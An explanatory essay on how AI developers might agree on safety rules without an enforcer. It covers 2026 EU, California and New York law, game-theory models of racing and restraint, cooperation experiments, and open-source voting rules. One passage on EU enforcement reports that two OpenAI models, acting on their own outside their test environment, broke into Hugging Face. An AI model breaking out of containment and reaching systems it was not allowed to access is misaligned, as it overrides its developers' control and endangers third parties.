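# Collective decisions about AI risk when no one can enforce them

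## What it means to decide without an enforcer

Collective decision-making without an enforcer is the problem of how a group can agree on rules, and keep them, when nobody has the power to make every member obey. Fishing fleets that share a stock of cod face this problem, as do states that negotiate over weapons, volunteers who write software together, and developers of advanced AI. Companies in the United States, China and a few other countries train the most capable AI systems, and no government, company or international body has authority over all of them. Yet some of the harms developers warn about, such as an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control, could reach people anywhere. If only half the developers take a precaution, people are still exposed to the risks from the other half's systems, and the developers who took it may lose customers.

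### The basic terms

An *enforcer* is an actor that can compel every party to comply. A city is an enforcer of parking rules, for example, because it can tow anyone's car for blocking a fire hydrant, even if the owner disagrees with the rule.

People follow many rules that have no enforcer. A *norm* is a rule people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches, like queueing at a bus stop. A *standard* is a written specification that many parties adopt, whether or not a law requires it. Printer makers and stationers, for example, use the same A4 measurements because other sizes would be inconvenient. A *commitment* is a stated promise by a named party about its own future conduct, such as a neighbour's promise to play no music after ten.

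Suppose the owners of two shops on the same street agree to close on Sundays. If one of them opens on a Sunday and serves the other's customers, that is *defection*, which means breaking or leaving an agreement to gain an advantage over those who keep it. A third shop that never agreed, and does well on Sundays because the other two are closed, is a *holdout*. *Durability* is how long a rule keeps changing behaviour after obeying it becomes a disadvantage. If Sunday trade was worth nothing when the owners agreed but became valuable in March, and both shops still close on Sundays in December, the agreement's durability so far is nine months, no matter how long it existed before March.

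The shops also show the difference between having no rule and having a rule that nobody can impose on everyone. The two owners who shook hands have a rule, unlike owners who have never discussed Sundays. Each knows what a breach would look like and can respond by opening too, but they can't make the third shop join. AI developers in 2026 are in much the same position. They work under statutes, joint pledges such as the White House Accord of September 2026, and their own *safety frameworks*, which are published policies on the safeguards a company will have in place before its models pass given levels of capability. Each of these rules covers only some developers.

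### The parties

A *frontier lab* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The American ones include Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind, which is based in Britain but American-owned. In theory any of them could slow or stop its work at any time, but each has reason to fear that it would be the only one to do so. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from the week in September when several of their leaders called for a slowdown, lists the obstacles: competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and a White House that does not want to lose the country's edge over China. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to list on the stock market, though OpenAI had put its listing off for the year.

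DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese AI labs, are based in Hangzhou. They answer to the Chinese government, and no American agency can order them to delay a model.

Both have released *open-weight models*, as has Meta, so open-weight developers overlap with the other groups. The developer of such a model publishes its trained parameters, which lets anyone run or change it. Because nobody can recall the copies, a promise to withdraw a dangerous model achieves little after publication, and any restraint has to come before it.

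Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and check what companies claim about safety. Some are nonprofits, such as METR in California, and others are public bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. They mostly see what a developer chooses to show them, and they cannot stop a release. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give some outside assessors the same ongoing access as an employee, which would make them *embedded evaluators*.

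A government can enforce rules inside its own borders, but governments dealing with each other are in the same position as the labs, because no body could compel all three of the United States, China and the European Union.

### Which laws bind whom in December 2026

Of the Western laws in force, the European Union's AI Act gives its regulator the most power. Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, must document them and publish a summary of the content used to train them. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office may demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it,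 and order corrective measures. It may also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

The office has started to use these powers. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked providers of the most advanced models extra questions. But the unit that evaluates models is small, with a staff of 36 according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office also depends on learning about incidents. In July, before the enforcement powers began, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting on their own outside the test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*,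 a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, writes that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The same report explains that the act covers providers outside the EU if they supply AI systems to the European market or if organisations in the EU use what those systems produce. The act does not cover a lab that stays out of Europe altogether.

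California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Under the statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. The statute lists ten topics the framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but it lets the company set those thresholds. The company may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

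California thus requires a company to keep its promises but lets it decide how much to promise. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank AEI, defends mandated transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That may well be right, but a company that comes to dislike its framework's requirements can still replace the framework with a weaker one and publish its reasons.

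New York's RAISE Act copies most of this design but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The state opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported. A week later its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Senate's text covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The attorney general may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company under the heavier duties, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. For a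 company that takes in $10 billion, it is 0.01 percent, compared with the EU's 3 percent.

Illinois has a similar law that starts in 2027, but the federal government has nothing comparable. As of 4 November, the current Congress had passed no law setting general rules for private AI systems, according to the Taiwanese news report *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would give the federal government that power and would override the states' AI laws, but the draft has no legal force. China has binding rules for AI services offered to its own public, but an American lab that offers none there can ignore them.

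A lab with no business in Europe, California or New York falls outside all three laws. A developer with $400 million in revenue avoids the heavier American duties, however capable its model. And none of the three laws limits how capable a model may become or how quickly a developer may build the next one, so a lab could obey them all and still race. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), a comparison of six ways of governing AI, calls the labs' voluntary commitments the mechanism actually in operation for the most capable systems. That was written in April, before the AI Office could fine a model provider, and the claim probably needs softening now. It still seems about right for decisions on whether to hold back a finished model or slow down work on the next.

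### The steps

Developers who want a common rule anyway have several jobs to do, roughly in this order:

1. Judge whether an agreement can hold. Each party will weigh what it gains by breaking the rule against what it loses when the others respond. An agreement is *self-enforcing* if each party does better to keep it than to break it, given those responses.
2. Choose how to decide. If everyone must consent, each party has a veto. If a majority is enough, the outvoted minority may walk away, and nobody can bring it back.
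3. Write the rule, so that both sides of a later dispute can tell whether someone broke it. A party may want a *conditional commitment*, a promise that takes effect only if a stated event occurs or if others do the same.
4. Choose what to measure. California and New York count the computing operations used in training, which is a number. "Dangerous capability" is not one until the labs agree on a test.
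5. Check compliance, without a right to enter anyone's building.
6. Answer breaches. The parties can't send the police, but they can publish what happened, withdraw cooperation or stop complying themselves.
7. Deal with the holdouts, who may gain from the restraint of everyone else.

In practice the steps depend on each other. A group has little reason to write a rule that nobody can check, and if it expects many holdouts, it may have to go back and ask for less.

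### Three questions for every case

The easiest evidence to collect about such rules is that companies comply with them, but it is also the weakest when the rules require what companies already do. For example, when the legislatures of California and New York wrote bills requiring developers to publish a safety framework, both noted in the text that the major developers already did so voluntarily. If those developers keep publishing, they comply with the law, but an observer learns almost nothing, because a company would do this whether or not it took the rule seriously.

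Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to be sincere or insincere about safety. If both kinds of lab would certainly obey a rule, the odds are still even after the lab obeys. Now suppose the rule requires the lab to hold back a finished model, and that 90 percent of sincere labs would do so but only 20 percent of insincere ones. A lab that obeys this rule is about 82 percent likely to be sincere (0.9 divided by the sum of 0.9 and 0.2). These figures are invented, but in general compliance is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that insincere labs would have behaved differently, usually because complying requires them to give something up.

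Each case should therefore be judged by whether anyone gave up revenue, customers or a lead in order to comply. This can be hard to establish from outside, because a company that says it held a model back for safety may also have been short of the chips to run it. Sometimes the difference is clear, though. The large American developers came round to supporting the RAISE Act after the governor had signed it. But at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, 張 recounts, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not commit to automatically stopping the release of a model that had not passed independent safety tests. That commitment would have required them to give up more than supporting the act did.

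Rules that are easy to follow are still useful. All drivers benefit from keeping to the same side of the road, and nobody gives up anything to do it. When a company breaks an easy rule, such as publishing a document on time, others learn that it probably won't keep harder commitments either.

It also matters whether labs kept following the rule after a rival broke it. A burden is fairly easy to accept when everyone shares it equally. If every lab delays its next model by a month, they all finish in the same order as before. But once one lab stops waiting, the others lose ground for as long as they keep their word, and that is when a rule without an enforcer is most likely to fail. Many rules are untested in this way, so we can't yet say that they work.

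How long the rule lasted also matters, counted from the day that following it meant giving something up. That time should be judged against the pace of the field. A lab that releases a new model every three months gives up little by holding one back for three weeks, but holding back releases for a year would put it four models behind.

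## Testing whether an agreement can hold by itself

Before anyone drafts a rule, it helps to work out what each party would do once the rule existed. Suppose two labs are thinking of holding back their next models until both have finished a set of safety tests. They could both wait, both release, or one could wait while the other releases. Ranking these outcomes from each lab's point of view shows whether a lab does better by breaking the rule when its rival keeps it, and whether it does better by breaking the rule when its rival breaks it too. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, sorts situations by the answers to these two questions.

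### Three games

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each lab does better by breaking the rule, whatever its rival does. The payoffs here are invented, and each cell lists Lab A's first.

| | Lab B restrains itself | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Lab A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Lab A does better by racing, whatever Lab B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if Lab B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if Lab B races. The same is true for Lab B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Neither can do better by changing course alone, which makes this outcome a *Nash equilibrium*. Promises don't help much, because even a lab that plans to race gains if its rival believes it will wait.

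A company deciding whether to hold back a finished model that customers would pay for seems to face this game. The four companies that would not promise New York's city council an automatic stop acted as the table predicts, though they may also have refused because they distrusted the tests.

The *stag hunt*, or assurance game, is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each can catch a hare alone.

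| | Lab B restrains itself | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Lab A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here a lab has no reason to cheat if it is sure its rival will hold back. But if Lab A thinks there is a probability q that Lab B will hold back, holding back is worth 4q to Lab A, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q). Holding back is better only if q is above two-thirds. If Lab A is only 60 percent sure that Lab B will hold back, it will race, even though both labs would prefer that neither did.

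Some decisions about dangerous capabilities may have this structure. If every lab believes that letting AI systems redesign themselves without human review could end in a loss of control, none wants to go first, but each may start if it suspects that another already has. Talking helps, but not completely, because a lab that has decided to race still gets 3 instead of 2 if the other holds back, so it has a reason to promise restraint. In a 1992 experiment by Cooper and colleagues, one player could message the other before a stag hunt. Players reached the efficient outcome only 65 percent of the time over 11 rounds, according to *Coordination with Communication under Oath*.

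In a *pure coordination game*, the parties only need to make the same choice. Two labs that want to compare their safety incidents need a common reporting format, and it hardly matters which.

| | Lab B uses format 1 | Lab B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A uses format 1** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Lab A uses format 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Nobody has to police an agreement that holds by itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* explains that a party that deviates from such an agreement hurts itself as well as the other party, so it can't free-ride.

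More often, somebody does care which option wins. Each lab would probably prefer the common test for dangerous capabilities to be the one its engineers already run. Game theorists illustrate this with two friends who want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Once they agree on a concert, neither has a reason to back out, but each may hold out for their favourite, and they may end up not going together at all. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to keep different developers' AI systems from clashing, argues that developers can settle such questions more easily while they don't know which arrangement will favour them. That is an argument for choosing the common safety test before any lab knows how it would score.

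### How beliefs about danger change the game

Two labs facing the same proposal can be in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on how dangerous they think racing is. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, works out how dangerous racing must seem for the prisoner's dilemma to become a stag hunt. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks.

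In their model, two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development, and one of them is certain to reach AGI first. The winner gets W and the other gets a smaller amount, L. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added risk of catastrophe. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

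(0.5 − x)(W − L) > c,

and a stag hunt if c is the larger side. The left side is what a country gains in expected winnings by racing against a careful rival.

Suppose W is 10, L is 2 and x is one quarter, so the left side is 2. A country's expected payoffs are then as follows.

| | If c = 1 | If c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| It races, the rival is careful | 7 | 5 |
| Both are careful | 6 | 6 |
| Both race | 5 | 3 |
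| It is careful, the rival races | 3 | 1 |

When the harm from racing is set at the lower value, a side scores 7 by racing against a careful rival and 6 if both are careful, so each side gains by breaking an agreement to be careful. At the higher value, neither side gains by racing against a careful rival. Evidence that racing is dangerous can therefore make an agreement possible where negotiation alone could not.

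The model assumes that both countries see the same danger, and this is probably where it fits AI worst. If one country believes c is 1, it will race whatever the other does. Even if the other believes c is 3, it can predict this and will race too, because it then gets 3 by racing and only 1 by staying careful. The model also treats the danger as complete once either country races, so a second racer adds nothing to it. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions to relax. In the example, if the second racer added more than 2 to the cost, a country would do better to stay careful even if its rival raced.

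### What repetition adds

Labs release models repeatedly, so a lab that cheats today faces its rivals' response in later rounds. T, for temptation, is the payoff for cheating while a rival shows restraint, R is the payoff when both show restraint, and P is the payoff when both race. The *discount factor*, d, is the present value of a payoff in the next round as a fraction of its face value. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 100 next round is worth 90 now.

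Suppose each lab holds back until the other cheats and then races for good, a strategy with the name *grim trigger*. A lab that keeps the agreement gets R in every round, which is worth R + dR + d²R + ..., or R/(1 − d). A lab that cheats gets T once and P ever after, which is worth T + dP/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d).

Multiplying by (1 − d) and collecting the terms in d gives

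d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the prisoner's dilemma table, T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, so d must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. When d is 0.5, both courses are worth 6.

This assumes that the rival notices at once and responds in the next round. If cheating goes unseen for k rounds, the cheat collects T in each of them, and the condition becomes

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With a lag of four rounds, d must be at least the fourth root of 0.5, about 0.84. A bigger reward for cheating also raises the minimum d. If T were 9, the labs would need a d of at least 0.75 with immediate detection and 0.93 with a lag of four rounds. Anything that speeds up detection, such as outside evaluators or records of computer use, makes an agreement easier to keep even if nobody becomes more patient.

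A known final round causes a different problem, because both labs will race in that round, when there is no future cooperation to protect. Since they will race in the last round anyway, they have nothing to lose by racing in the one before, and the same applies to every earlier round. By this reasoning, a pause that ends on a fixed date is weaker than one with no set end.

Grim trigger is also a rather implausible threat, because both labs know that after a breach they would do better to resume cooperating. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) examines a more forgiving strategy called Getting-Even, in which a lab that cheated for one round must then hold back for one round while its rival races. In the table above, the lab that cheats gets 5 and then 0, when it could have had 3 and 3. The wronged lab gets 5 during the punishment, so it has no reason to call the punishment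 off. For two labs of about equal strength, this seems a more believable threat than racing forever.

### A race that one winner could end

Large companies are usually patient enough for an agreement to hold. If a company values next year's profit at 90 percent of this year's, it values next month's at about 99 percent of this month's. But d also includes the chance that there will be a next round. If a lab might gain a lead that nobody could ever close, d is the lab's patience multiplied by the probability that this hasn't happened by the next round. The following table uses the original payoffs and assumes a perfectly patient lab.

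| Rounds until the rival responds | Lowest d at which restraint holds | Highest chance per round that the race ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 16% |
| 12 | 0.94 | 6% |

If two labs decide each month whether to comply, and would take a year to catch each other cheating, their agreement can hold only when the chance of the race ending in any given month is at most about 6 percent. Even that limit is too high, because it ignores what the winner gets. If cheating also improves a lab's chance of winning, the temptation to cheat grows as the race nears its end and there is less future cooperation to lose.

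Abraham and colleagues include the prize in a repeated version of their model. In each round AGI may arrive and end the game, and until it does, both countries earn returns on their investments. Suppose that in the earlier example with c at 1, two careful countries earn 2 each per round, two racing countries earn 1 each, and a lone racer earns 4 while its careful rival earns nothing. By their formula, grim trigger then sustains restraint if AGI has a 30 percent chance of arriving in each round, but not if the chance is 40 percent. So the same two countries could keep an agreement for years and abandon it once they believe AGI is near. The model holds the chance of arrival fixed, but in practice racing would probably raise it.

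*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models only the end of the race to build powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much teams mind losing, from 0, where they don't care who succeeds, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

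When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival with the same safety level. Against this, the cut adds risk in the one case out of n in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. When every team knows every capability, the leader needs only enough of a margin to stay ahead of the second team, and it cuts safety when the second team is close. With μ at 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

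| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, capabilities unknown | 50% | 80% |
| Full enmity, capabilities public | 67% | 83% |
| Half enmity, capabilities unknown | 0% | 60% |
| Half enmity, capabilities public | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity increase the risk, as one would expect, but surprisingly, so does more information. This doesn't necessarily count against inspection, because the teams choose their level of safety once and can't respond to one another. In a repeated game, labs need information about each other's conduct to punish cheating. Together, the two results suggest that an agreement should reveal how carefully each lab works and as little as possible about who is ahead. That is hard to arrange, because a safety test of a new AI model tends to show how capable it is.

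The assumption of a single finish line fits AI worst. Labs release several models a year, and any of these could do harm, including one from a lab in fourth place. Labs also publish benchmark results with their releases, so the bottom rows of the table, where capabilities are public, are closer to their situation than the assumption that nobody knows any lab's capabilities.

Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, object that Armstrong and colleagues leave out how teams adapt over time and how rewards or punishments might change their behaviour. They propose evolutionary models instead, in which teams choose SAFE or UNSAFE in each round and copy whatever has worked for others. Choosing SAFE is slower and costs more.

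Under the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, UNSAFE teams always earn more than SAFE teams if no one punishes them, so UNSAFE spreads. Suppose instead that each SAFE team that meets an UNSAFE one gives up 1 to reduce that team's payoff by 4. If a share q of teams play SAFE, they earn 4q − 1 on average, while UNSAFE teams earn 1. SAFE then spreads only if more than half the teams already play it, and declines if fewer do.

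The punishments Han and colleagues consider include refusing to share knowledge, damaging an unsafe team's reputation so that it can't recruit, and cyber-attacks, which would be a crime in most places. A more basic problem is that evolutionary models describe large populations whose members copy successful strategies over many rounds. There are only a handful of frontier labs, their managers plan ahead, and the labs may not get many rounds.

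### How many parties an agreement can hold

With more than two parties, threats become harder to believe. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties that no third party can enforce. In two models, such treaties did little better than no cooperation when many countries shared a resource.

An example from Barrett's 1998 paper shows why. Suppose there are five countries, and each one that shows restraint loses 4 but gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. A country that shows restraint alone ends up 1 worse off. If two do, each gets 6 − 4 = 2. If all five do, each gets 15 − 4 = 11. The best outcome would be for all five to sign a treaty, but only two will. Once two have signed, a third would get 5 by joining and 6 by staying out. Neither of the two leaves, because the other would then stop as well and both would get nothing. The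 treaty is stable, but the five countries together get 22 when they could have had 55.

The five can't fix this by threatening to abandon the treaty if anyone leaves. Everyone knows that if one did leave, the remaining four would carry on, because they would get 8 each by doing so and 0 by stopping. In this model, a treaty grows only to the smallest number of members for whom cooperating is better than giving up. That number can be large if the benefit is small compared with the cost, so agreements among many parties hold by themselves mainly when they achieve little. Barrett calculates that 150 countries can sustain full cooperation with a cost of 149 and a benefit of 1, but each country then receives 150 at a cost of 149, a net gain of only 1.

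Other economists have tested how far this depends on the details of the model. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* reports that no more than three countries sign in the standard model, and that adding trade between countries can make the stable group considerably larger, but without the deeper emissions cuts one would hope for. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that the pessimistic consensus came from particular worked examples. They found that coalitions could be of any size under some other cost functions.

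The assumption that each party's restraint adds the same amount of protection is questionable for AI. It may be roughly true of everyday misuse, where each careful lab removes some of the opportunities. It is less plausible for a system that escapes its developer's control, if one such escape could harm everybody. Suppose restraint is worth 11 to each of five labs if all of them practise it and is useless otherwise. If one lab leaves, the others have no reason to continue, so their threat to stop is believable, and all five can stay in. This is a stag hunt with five players. However, a single holdout, perhaps one that doesn't believe in the danger, can ruin the agreement for the rest. Offering to share technology with a lagging lab might persuade it to take part, since the offer would change its payoffs.

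Barrett warns against carelessly applying the theory to companies. If the law allows firms to cooperate, they can sign a contract and enforce it in court. If the law forbids cooperation, they may not be able to negotiate openly, so we can't assume they will find the best deal available to them. Labs in one country may be in either position, depending on competition law. Labs in the United States and China are closer to the countries in the model, because no court has authority over both.

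### What people do in experiments

All these models assume that parties pursue only their own payoffs. People in experiments often don't, which could make agreements stronger or weaker than the models predict.

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, gave groups of people a shared resource. In the basic design, each person repeatedly divided tokens between the resource and an outside activity that paid a fixed wage (Ostrom 1998, *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*). The more the group took from the resource, the worse it did. With 10 tokens each and no way to talk or punish, groups earned on average 37 percent of the maximum. With 25 tokens each, they overused the resource so much that they earned −3 percent, a small net loss.

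Ostrom and colleagues then tried three remedies. In some groups, members could talk, either once or repeatedly; in others, they could punish one another but not talk; and in the rest, they talked once and could punish afterwards. The researchers concluded that people can govern themselves without an outside enforcer. But the groups stayed together and nobody knew which round would be the last, so punishing someone could benefit the punisher in later rounds. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether people would punish without expecting to gain from it.

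*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) reports an experiment designed to remove that self-interest. Fehr and Gächter recruited 112 students from fields other than economics and put them in groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and chose how many to give to a common project. Each token given paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the giver lost 0.6 and the group as a whole gained. If all four gave everything, each ended the round with 32. If nobody gave anything, each kept 20. A student who gave nothing while the other three gave everything got 44. So (T − R)/(T − P) is (44 − 32)/(44 − 20) = 0.5, the same as in the example of the labs.

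The students played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, some in the opposite order. In the punishment rounds, they saw what each member had given and could assign points to one another. Each point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10 percent, and the punisher paid between 1 token for one point and 30 tokens for ten. Some groups stayed together, while others changed at random after every round. Everyone knew that there would be exactly ten rounds, so purely selfish players should never have punished and never have given anything. The average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were quite different:

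| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Students punished people they would almost certainly never meet again, and they punished the lowest contributors most. In the groups that stayed together, someone who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average. That would cut a lone free rider's earnings from 44 tokens to about 14. Contributions also jumped in the first round after punishment became possible, before anybody had used it. But two of the ten groups that stayed together did much worse than the rest, with contributions finishing at 13.5 and 10.5 tokens.

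Punishment doesn't always work, even in the laboratory. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, Cason and Gangadharan (2016) used a shared resource with nonlinear costs and benefits, which they consider more realistic. The power to punish didn't increase cooperation, whether or not participants could talk to each other. Nonbinding informal agreements worked significantly better. Fehr and Gächter's effect may have been large partly because their game was so simple that everyone could see what a fair contribution was. AI labs would have to argue at length about what counts as a fair share of restraint.

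It is unclear how much of this applies to companies. Fehr and Gächter trace the punishment to anger, and the students in their experiment earned only about $34 each for two hours. A chief executive may be just as angry at a rival that breaks its word, but has to justify to a board spending a billion dollars to punish it. On the other hand, labs deal with each other for years under their own names, which gives them more reason to punish than anonymous students had. The stakes may matter less than how easily the students could detect cheating and punish it. They learned exactly what everyone had contributed right after each round and could punish immediately. They also couldn't leave the group. A lab may take months to learn that a rival has cheated, and it has little power over a rival that refuses to join.

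Field studies partly address the objection about small stakes, because farmers and fishers depend on their shared resources for a living. Ostrom cites research on more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, where crude canals run by farmers supported higher crop yields than modern ones run by the government. But groups like these tend to admit people who live permanently nearby and need the resource to last, and no farmer can gain permanent control of the river by taking more water this year. Barrett adds that such groups work in places where a central government could intervene. No central government could do the same for an agreement between American and Chinese labs.

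## Choosing a decision rule: methods from open-source projects

Even if an agreement would hold without enforcement, the parties still have to choose one, and they may disagree. Open-source projects have decades of experience with this problem. They write software whose code anyone may read, change and pass on, and many of their contributors are volunteers who can quit at any time. Under the constitution of Debian (2022), a project that builds a free operating system, people may decline any task but may not actively work against the project's decisions.

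### Rough consensus at the Internet Engineering Task Force

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes standards that computers use to exchange data over the Internet. Anyone may take part, and it has no members, so there is no clear way to decide who could vote. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains how its working groups make decisions without voting.

Suppose a group has to choose between two data formats. If the chair asks whether everyone is happy with the first, some people will object, but perhaps even more would object to the second. Resnick advises the chair to ask instead who cannot live with the first format, and why. The group must then deal with each technical objection by changing the proposal, persuading the objector, or concluding that the fault is not worth fixing. In the last case the chair can declare *rough consensus* despite the objection,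 but must explain the decision to the objector, who can appeal.

Consensus in the IETF depends on whether objections have been answered, not on how many people are on each side. If 100 people support a protocol and five point out that it will congest the network, there is no consensus until someone answers them. If an objector who has already had an answer recruits 100 colleagues from sales and marketing who have nothing to add, the chair can overrule them all. People at IETF meetings sometimes hum for or against an option instead of raising their hands, but the hum only helps the chair decide where to start the discussion.

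This gives the chair a lot of power, and Resnick concedes that many groups have drifted towards voting. The method also works best when objections are about engineering. A group can check whether a protocol will congest a network, but if a lab objects that a safety rule will cost it a billion dollars, it may be right, and discussion won't remove the objection. IETF participants are also usually in something close to a coordination game. Those who lose an argument still have a good reason to use the standard, because a product that can't communicate with everyone else's is not much use.

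### Lazy consensus and the veto at Apache

The Apache Software Foundation is an American nonprofit that hosts several hundred software projects. According to Apache OpenOffice's *How are decisions made in the project?*, anyone may express an opinion, but only members of a project's management committee have binding votes.

Open-source projects make most decisions without a vote. A developer announces a change and says they will go ahead if nobody objects within three days. Under this rule, called *lazy consensus*, silence counts as assent, so busy volunteers don't have to approve things they don't care about.

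When a change does go to a vote, people write +1 for yes and −1 for no. Voting usually stays open for at least 72 hours so that people in every time zone can take part. Some voters use fractions, such as −0.9, which means that they really dislike the idea but won't stand in the way. A change to the code normally needs three +1 votes and no −1. A −1 is a veto that nobody else can override, but it counts only if the objector gives a technical reason, such as a security hole.

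Vetoes apply only to code. A simple majority decides questions of procedure, and a new release needs at least three +1 votes and more votes for than against.

The Apache Software Foundation's *How Apache Projects Use Consensus* raises and rejects the concern that giving so many people a veto would cause gridlock. This seems fair for code, since the author can often rewrite a change to remove the fault. Gridlock would be harder to avoid if the objector opposed the whole purpose of the change.

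### Ranked voting at Debian

At Debian, an elected leader's delegates decide who becomes a developer, and each developer makes decisions about their own work. The developers together can overrule the leader by a *general resolution*. One developer proposes it with the support of five sponsors, and others can add competing options during two to three weeks of discussion. The developers then rank the options, including "none of the above".

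Debian counts the ballots by comparing options two at a time. One option defeats another if more voters rank it higher. An option drops out if it doesn't defeat "none of the above", or if too few voters prefer it to "none of the above". The minimum is 1.5 times the square root of the number of developers, or 48 voters in a project of 1,000. If one remaining option defeats all the others, it wins. If the results go in a circle, so that A defeats B, B defeats C and C defeats A, Debian disregards the defeat with the fewest voters on the winning side and checks again for a winner.

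Some decisions need more than a majority, such as amending the constitution, which takes three votes in favour for each vote against. Developers who lose a vote don't have to help carry out the result, and they can leave whenever they like. Delegates can expel developers, but a general resolution can overrule that decision.

### Python replaces its leader

The developers of Python, one of the most popular programming languages, had to choose a decision rule after their leader resigned. Guido van Rossum, who created the language, had the last word as "benevolent dictator for life" until July 2018, when he stepped down after a bitter argument over a small addition to the language. *Transfer of power* (Hardy, 2018) quotes his message telling the other developers that they would be on their own. *Python post-Guido* (Edge, 2018) reports that he named no successor and left them to work out how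 to govern the project.

Python's core developers first had to agree on how to vote on a new governance model. In October they planned to choose between six proposals by *instant runoff*, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and passes its votes to each voter's next choice. Both the method and the list of proposals changed before the vote (Edge, 2018, *Python gets a new governance model*). In December the developers ranked seven proposals and an eighth option, "further discussion", and compared them in pairs, as Debian does. Of the 94 people entitled to vote, 62 did. The winner defeated the runner-up by 40 votes to 22 and "further discussion" by 57 to 4 (Python, 2018).

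The winning plan, *PEP 8016* (Smith and Stufft, 2018), created a council of five that the core developers elect after each major release. The council can accept or reject changes to the language, but Smith and Stufft urge it to seek consensus and use its powers as little as possible. No more than two members may work for the same employer. Two-thirds of the core developers who vote can dismiss the council, and the council needs four of its five votes to expel a core developer.

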